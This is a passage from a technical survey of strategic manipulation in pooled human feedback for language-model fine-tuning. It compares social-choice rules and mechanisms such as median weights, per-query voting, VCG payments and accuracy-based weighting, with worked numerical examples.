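If everyone takes part, the rule returns all four responses. If rater 6 abstains, it returns $\{a,b,c\}$, which leaves out his last choice. Under an even draw, the probability of each of his top three responses rises from a quarter to a third, so he is sure to benefit. With at least five responses and seven raters, every Pareto-optimal rule that treats responses alike and depends only on which response wins each contest has a similar weakness under Fishburn's test, even when rankings are strict.

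Rules that always return one winner behave differently. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that the Borda count and other scoring rules are then immune to complete abstention, while every Condorcet extension is vulnerable if there are enough alternatives and voters. *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel, 2019) estimated how often a voter could gain by abstaining under several such extensions. With four alternatives, the probability was below 4% for every rule except Copeland's under all the preference models tested, but it rose considerably with more alternatives.

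Scoring rules are easier to manipulate when a rater can choose which labels to withhold. *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) considers people who may omit comparisons, invent comparisons on which they have no opinion, or reverse their true ones. If a rule counts wins, a rater can omit the comparisons that his favourite's rival would win. In the earlier example with 18 labels, rater 3 could skip the pairs $a,c$ and $a,d$. That would reduce $a$ from 8 wins to 6, and his favourite $b$ would lead with 7.

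The Bradley-Terry fit resists this omission because it compares each response's wins with the number of labels it received, but it does not resist all omissions. Suppose rater 1 ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, rater 2 ranks $c \succ a \succ b$, and raters 3 and 4 rank $b \succ a \succ c$. With complete labels, $a$ and $b$ have five wins each and equal scores. If rater 3 skips the comparison of $a$ with $c$, $b$ moves ahead by about 0.11, and the outcome changes from $\{a,b\}$ to $\{b\}$ even though he gave no false labels.

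Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that the only scoring rule that resists both omission and reversal, or both omission and invention, is the one that always returns every alternative. Some other scoring rules resist omission alone, but counting wins does not. They count a manipulation only if it replaces one sole winner with another, which is also a gain by Kelly's standard, but they allow several people with the same preferences to act together.

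### Who labels what

A developer can also influence the result by choosing which opinions to collect. In their work on feedback gerrymandering, Liu and colleagues study a collector who assigns honest judges to items. The collector cannot change how many items each person judges or how many people judge each item. In some experiments, the demographic make-up of each item's panel is fixed too. Suppose Alice tends to call health advice unsafe and Bob tends to call political responses unsafe. Giving Alice the health item and Bob the political one, instead of the reverse, makes two "unsafe" judgments more likely without changing either count.

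The collector in their experiments predicts people's judgments from their past ones, then assigns people to items so that the predicted total is as high or as low as possible. A shared scoring model then trains on the average of the real judgments from the people assigned to each item. The researchers simulated this with DICES, a dataset of opinions on whether chatbot responses are safe, and compared the steered assignments with six that ignored past judgments.

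| Design | People | Judgments per person | Change in share of new items flagged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 3 | +63 points |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 3 | +5 points |
| Larger dataset, 144 training items | 144 | 3 | +9 points |
| Larger dataset, 432 training items | 144 | 9 | +6 points |

In an initial comparison on the first split, the share of flagged items rose from 16% to 72%. The effect was much less certain elsewhere. In the last design, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −3 to +14 points, and an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments gave −6 points.

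A second dataset contained 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. Steering raised the trained model's scores by 3.6 points or lowered them by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. To do this, the collector needed to know how each person had judged each video. When the researchers shuffled which videos each person's past judgments referred to, the gap between the models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to about zero. When they fixed half of the assignments by a rule that ignored judgments, the gap fell to 2.8 points.

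Liu and colleagues also prove that a collector who knows everyone's rankings can sometimes produce any pattern of majorities. For three responses, they construct 27 strict rankings under which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$, each by 15 to 12. Each person labels only one pair, and each pair gets nine labels. The collector can preserve each majority by 7 to 2 or reverse it by 6 to 3, depending on who is assigned to which pair. The collector can therefore make $a$, the Condorcet winner, lose to both other responses, or create a cycle. A Kelly-strategyproof rule does not prevent this, because no rater misreports.

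### Several accounts and other motives

Strategyproofness also assumes a fixed group of raters. Suppose three people prefer $a$ to $b$ and two prefer $b$ to $a$. If one of the two opens two more accounts and reports his true preference from each, $b$ wins by four to three. Every report is truthful, so this is not manipulation as the theorems define it. Brandt's result on groups means only that, if his preferences are strict, he cannot be sure of gaining by lying through the accounts once he has them.

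The Pareto rule is an exception because extra copies of a ranking do not change which responses dominate which. False rankings from the extra accounts do not bring a sure gain either, for the same reason that a single false ranking does not. Under random dictatorship, by contrast, a person with ten accounts is ten times as likely as someone with one account to decide the outcome in a given draw.

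Pay and effort can also matter more to a labeller than how the model turns out. If a contractor earns a fixed amount per label and needs two minutes to read a pair carefully but ten seconds to click at random, random clicking pays him 12 times as much per hour. One label among thousands will hardly change the model, so he loses almost nothing by guessing. Even a strategyproof rule, which gives him no reason to prefer a false label to a true one, gives him no reason to find out which label is true. Developers can test hired raters with questions whose answers they already know, but Cai and Li point out that this is not possible with users who write their own prompts.

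## Other ways to limit gaming

Kelly's test leaves the final choice open, and it protects less well against gaming once raters can guess how the developer will make that choice. Several methods designed for preference learning produce a finished policy and give raters little or no reason to lie, even if they know exactly how the method works. But each relies on strong assumptions about what raters want or what the developer can measure.

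### A median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which again treats a rater's reward as a weighted sum of features.

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels, which gives one estimated list of weights per rater.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the rater used.
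3. Pick one list of weights from each region and take the median across raters, separately for each feature. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The final step is the pessimistic one. It avoids policies that look good only because the labels reveal little about them.

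Suppose first that the developer knows the weights exactly and can set the average level of each feature independently, between fixed limits. The best policy for the median weights then sets each feature to its upper limit if its median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. Only the sign matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes warmth votes for more of it by reporting honestly, and overstating how much he likes it doesn't change the result. If the median is negative despite his positive report, no other report of his can make it positive. He therefore never gains by lying, whatever the others report. This holds even with ties, because a rater who is indifferent to a feature gains nothing by lying about it.

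The argument fails if the developer cannot set the features independently, so the method requires the attainable combinations of features to fill a box, or hyperrectangle. Suppose the only available responses are $a$, with brevity $\frac12$ and warmth $\frac12$, and $b$, with brevity $\frac34$ and warmth $0$.

| Rater | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
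| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The median weights are 3 and 2, which give $a$ a score of 2.5 and $b$ a score of 2.25, so the method picks $a$. Rater 1 prefers $b$, which is worth 3.75 to him against 3.5 for $a$. If he reports no interest in warmth, the median weight on warmth drops to zero and $b$ wins by 2.25 to 1.5. He does like warmth, but here he can only get it by giving up brevity. If responses with all four combinations of these levels existed and raters reported honestly, the method would pick the one with brevity $\frac34$ and warmth $\frac12$. No rater prefers any other combination, so none would have a reason to lie.

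With 20 features, a box has more than a million corners, and the model must be able to reach each one on average over its prompts. But real features often conflict. A one-line answer, for instance, cannot contain three worked examples.

When the developer has to estimate the weights from $n$ labels per rater, a small incentive to lie remains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more than

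$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by labelling according to false weights, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ the number of raters. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs he labelled say little about some of the policies that could result. Four times as many labels halve the bound. Some gain remains possible because an estimation error can flip the sign of a weight close to zero, so a rater may exaggerate to make his sign clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration does not worsen their guarantee on the quality of the policy.

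The factor $C$ depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, $C$ includes a factor of about 150, because a rater who almost always picks the same side reveals little about how strongly he prefers it. The bound may greatly overstate the real gain, but it offers little assurance for a reward model with thousands of features and a few hundred labels per rater.

If raters are honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

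$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the best policy. The term on the left allows for the difference between median and average weights, and the term on the right for estimation error. Because of the factor $k$ in the estimation term, a developer who recruits ten times as many raters needs about 100 times as many labels from each of them to keep that term from growing.

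The bound also needs the population's median weights to equal its average weights, as they do when preferences are spread symmetrically. The proof takes this for granted. Suppose 60% of raters give information about financial aid a weight of −0.1, and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so including the information is best overall. But the median is −0.1, and recruiting more raters makes the method more likely to leave the information out. As in the Pell Grant example, a nearly indifferent majority outweighs a minority with strong preferences. The box assumption lets the method avoid the $k$-fold loss that other strategyproof methods can incur, but it does not guarantee a good policy when preferences are lopsided.

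### A separate vote on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two responses. For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of one response minus those of the other. A model with weights $\theta$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, and its impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

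The impact is a list of numbers, one per feature, that shows how far the model shifts each feature compared with a coin toss on every query. A rater's benefit from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by his weight on that feature, so two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the set of attainable impacts the impact space and prove that a single model can produce any given impact inside it. No model can produce an impact on the boundary, but one can come as close as the developer likes.

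A developer can use this to hold a vote on each query. Each rater's reported weights imply a preferred response, the majority decides the query, and the developer then looks for the model whose impact matches all these decisions combined. A rater's benefit is a sum with one term per query. His vote on a query affects only that term and can only move the decision toward the response he votes for, so reporting his true weights gives him the best possible vote on every query.

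The circular profile shows how this differs from the top cycle. Suppose the three pairs of responses come up equally often and rater 3 values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0. The majority picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, which gives him 0.63 on average. If he reports $a \succ c \succ b$, only the contest between $a$ and $c$ changes, and his average drops to 0.6. The same report raised his average under an even draw from the top cycle because it removed $b$ from the choice set, but here $b$ still beats $c$.

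However, this example's votes don't produce a useful model. The feature differences around a cycle add up to zero, so the impact is also zero, and the matching model picks either option with equal probability on every query. The method also fits language models imperfectly, because it deals with choices between two options, while a user wants one answer out of countless possible ones.

Wojtowicz and colleagues exclude raters who are exactly indifferent on some query, but note that any tie-break would keep the method strategyproof. They are right because an indifferent rater's vote affects only a decision that makes no difference to him. In the tied cycle, by contrast, rater 3's ranking of two equally good responses determined whether a third, which he disliked, could win.

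A careless tie-break can still let a dominated option win. Suppose two raters see no difference between $a$ and $b$, and a third prefers $a$. If the developer counts both indifferent raters as voting for $b$, then $b$ wins by two to one although $a$ dominates it. Letting indifferent raters abstain avoids this and keeps the vote strategyproof.

Even without ties, separate votes can produce a model that everyone likes less than another model. Suppose the model decides whether to add a joke, whether to add an emoji and whether to add a closing summary, and each decision comes up equally often. The table shows how much each rater values each addition compared with leaving it out.

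| | Joke | Emoji | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The majority favours each addition by two to one. Every rater then gets a total of −1 from the three decisions, while a model that never adds anything would give every rater zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove only that the method is unanimous, meaning it gives raters their ideal model if they all have the same preferences. Following a randomly drawn rater on each query still includes each addition two thirds of the time, so each rater's total averages about −0.67.

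### When pooled labels are strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF on pooled labels approaches a strategyproof rule as raters' answers become deterministic. This result appears to contradict the earlier examples of profitable lies.

At the best fit, the predicted labels have the same total effect on the features as the real ones. If training and deployment use the same mix of queries, the model therefore has the same impact as drawing one rater at random for each query and copying that rater's label. When raters always choose the response they prefer, this is a random dictatorship on each query, which is strategyproof. Pooled labels are enough to run a random dictatorship when the model only ever chooses between two responses, because the developer then needs only the share of raters who prefer each, but they are not enough for three or more.

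The effect of the lie with 18 labels depends heavily on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose rater 3 values $b$ at 1, $a$ at 0.6, and $c$ and $d$ at zero.

| Use of the fitted scores | Value to rater 3, honest | Value to rater 3, lying |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses between two of the four responses, picked at random, with $\beta = 1$ | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| The model chooses among all four, with $\beta = 5$ | 0.61 | 0.96 |

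The theorem covers only the case where the model chooses between two responses, and each response's share of the output equals its share of the 18 labels. The lie moves two labels from $a$ to $c$ and $d$, which he likes less, while $b$ still has seven. When the model chooses among all four responses and is trained hard, nearly all the output goes to the top scorer, and the lie makes $b$ the top scorer.

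The definition of an honest label also matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect an honest rater to follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they count it as misreporting if he makes his labels more consistent than those probabilities imply. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy in this way, this kind of exaggeration always benefits the rater, and more exaggeration benefits him more. Yet most people would call a rater honest if he always chose the response he preferred. If every rater does so at least 99% of the time on each query, the model's impact differs from that of the strategyproof rule by at most about 1% of the average size of the feature differences.

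The result also requires the model's features to capture what raters want, which the single weight for length in the earlier example did not.

### Charging raters for their influence

Every strategyproof method is equivalent to offering each rater a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other raters' reports, and giving them their favourite outcome from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for their setting, following earlier work in economics. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism adds prices to the menu.

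Let $\hat r_j(\pi)$ be the reward from policy $\pi$ according to rater $j$'s report. The developer chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest reported total, and rater $i$ pays

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(\pi)-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(\hat\pi).$$

This is the loss that his participation causes the others. His report doesn't affect the maximum, so he does best when the sum of his own true reward and the others' reported rewards is as high as possible. If he reports honestly, the developer maximises that sum.

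In the earlier example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, rater 1 raised his reward from $\frac12$ to $\frac34$ by pretending to dislike warmth. With VCG payments, he pays nothing if he is honest. If he lies, he pays $\frac12$, the amount rater 2 loses, and ends up with only $\frac14$.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to groups of customers, such as hospitals in one city, that share a fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports its reward function and its size. The developer maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the payments have to account for the penalty too. Without payments, a group that gives every response a positive value but prefers some to others can always gain by misreporting, whatever the other groups report. For example, it can understate the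 value of its least favourite response. With payments, a group gains nothing by misreporting its reward function or inflating its size. Sun and colleagues also show that small errors in the reported rewards leave only a small incentive to lie.

VCG payments require rewards and money to be measured on the same scale. A wealthy campaigner can then truthfully report that he values a certain model very highly, and pay to have it chosen. Hospitals may accept being charged for their influence, but hired raters expect to be paid. The developer could also pay everyone a fixed fee out of his own funds without affecting the incentives.

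A group of raters can also game the mechanism by misreporting together. Suppose raters 1 and 3 each give brevity a weight of 1 and warmth none, while rater 2 gives warmth a weight of 2 and brevity none. Honest reports select $a$, and raters 1 and 3 each get $\frac12$ and pay nothing. If both overstate their weight fourfold, the developer selects $b$, and each gets $\frac34$. Rater 3's false report makes $b$ look as good as $a$ for the raters other than rater 1, so rater 1 still pays nothing, and rater 1's false report does the same for rater 3. Set-monotonic rules protect better against groups, because when rankings are strict, no group can misreport to get a set that every member is sure to prefer.

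Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, adapt the payments to people who can compare options but can't put a price on them. A planner chooses $K$ informative pairs for each person, estimates that person's costs from the answers with a Bradley-Terry model, and computes the decision and the payments from the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a person gains no more from false answers than an amount that shrinks like

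$$d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The bound covers any pattern of false answers, whereas the median method's bound covers only answers that follow some false set of weights. But it requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per person, which is 120 for 15 features and about half a million for 1,000.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that shift their electricity use, not on language models. After 1,000 comparisons per household, the largest gain from the biases they tried was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid each household its estimated cost. They assume that the planner knows how random each person's answers are. Otherwise, someone who answers more consistently would seem to have more at stake. They also note that VCG payments need not balance, so the planner may lose money.

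Other payment schemes compare raters' answers with one another. Rawat mentions two that work without a known correct answer, output agreement and the Bayesian truth serum. Output agreement pays a rater when his answer matches someone else's. If 70% of raters prefer $a$, a rater who prefers $b$ has a 30% chance of payment if he answers honestly and a 70% chance if he lies. The Bayesian truth serum also asks raters to predict the others' answers and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted, so a rater with a minority opinion can still be paid. These schemes could give a contractor a reason to read the responses carefully, but a campaigner may be willing to give up the payment to get the model he wants.

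### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward raters with influence instead of money. In each round, every rater reports the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains the model on a weighted average of the reports. After deployment, the developer learns from customers which response was better. For a report $x$ and an outcome $p$ of 1 or 0, he multiplies the rater's weight by

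$$1-\alpha(x-p)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how severe the penalty is. If a round has several questions, he averages the squared errors.

If a rater believes the first response will prove better with probability $q$ and reports $x$, his expected squared error is $q(1-x)^2+(1-q)x^2$. This is smallest at $x=q$, so he keeps the most weight by reporting what he believes.

Truthfulness depends on the exact formula for the weights. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that a standard alternative, multiplying the weight by $e^{-\eta(x-p)^2}$, is not truthful. With $\eta = 1$, a rater who believes the probability is 80% does best to report about 90%. They also prove that raters can side with the majority to game a common method that estimates reliability from the reports alone.

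With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, the squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ per round. For 50 raters, this bound takes 282 rounds, or more than five years of weekly updates, to fall below 0.25. A developer could guarantee a squared error of 0.25 by ignoring the raters and always answering 50%. In practice the weights may adapt much faster. In a simulation with five raters, they came to reflect each rater's accuracy within 100 rounds.

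The method only works if the developer can eventually check the answers. The 2026 paper uses questions such as whether a road is congested, which traffic sensors can later confirm. The developer has no similar way to check which of two answers has the better tone. The developer could use customers' reactions, but raters would then be predicting what customers like instead of reporting their own preferences. If 70% of customers prefer long answers, a rater who dislikes them has an expected error of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.7 for reporting zero. Raters with unusual tastes therefore lose influence unless they report other people's tastes instead of their own.

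The proof of truthfulness also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A campaigner could build up weight with honest reports and then lie in the final round, when losing that weight no longer matters. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters care about the final policy instead.

The different assumptions also explain why the two groups disagree about medians. Hao and Duan (2024) prove that taking the median report does not ensure truthful reporting, because a rater who wants the developer to adopt his own number will report whatever number the others are converging on. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume in their median method that raters care about where the median lies, not whose report it is.

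### The methods compared

An and Du recommend Condorcet-consistent rules, which they consider harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. By Kelly's test, any such advantage disappears once raters can be indifferent, but the methods designed for preference learning can all accommodate indifference. The table lists what each approach requires and what the developer gives up.

| Method | What raters may know | Are ties safe? | How decisive is the output? | What the developer gives up |
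|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal covering set and similar rules (Kelly) | All rankings, but nothing about the tie-break | No | One response if there is a Condorcet winner, otherwise often several | Protection once raters can guess the tie-break |
| Pareto rule (Kelly) | All rankings, but nothing about the tie-break | Yes | Often keeps most of the list | A clear choice |
| Median of weights | Everything, though small gains remain possible | Yes | One policy | Strength of preference, and any use where features depend on each other |
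| Majority vote on each query | Everything | Yes | One of two responses per query | Models that everyone might prefer |
| Random dictatorship on each query | Everything | Yes | A lottery between two responses | Majority decisions and compromises |
| VCG payments | Everything, if raters act alone | Yes | The policy with the highest total reward | Simple payment of raters, and protection against groups |
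| Weights based on accuracy | Everything, if raters only want weight | Yes, as a report of 50% | One weighted average | Unusual tastes, and questions without a checkable answer |
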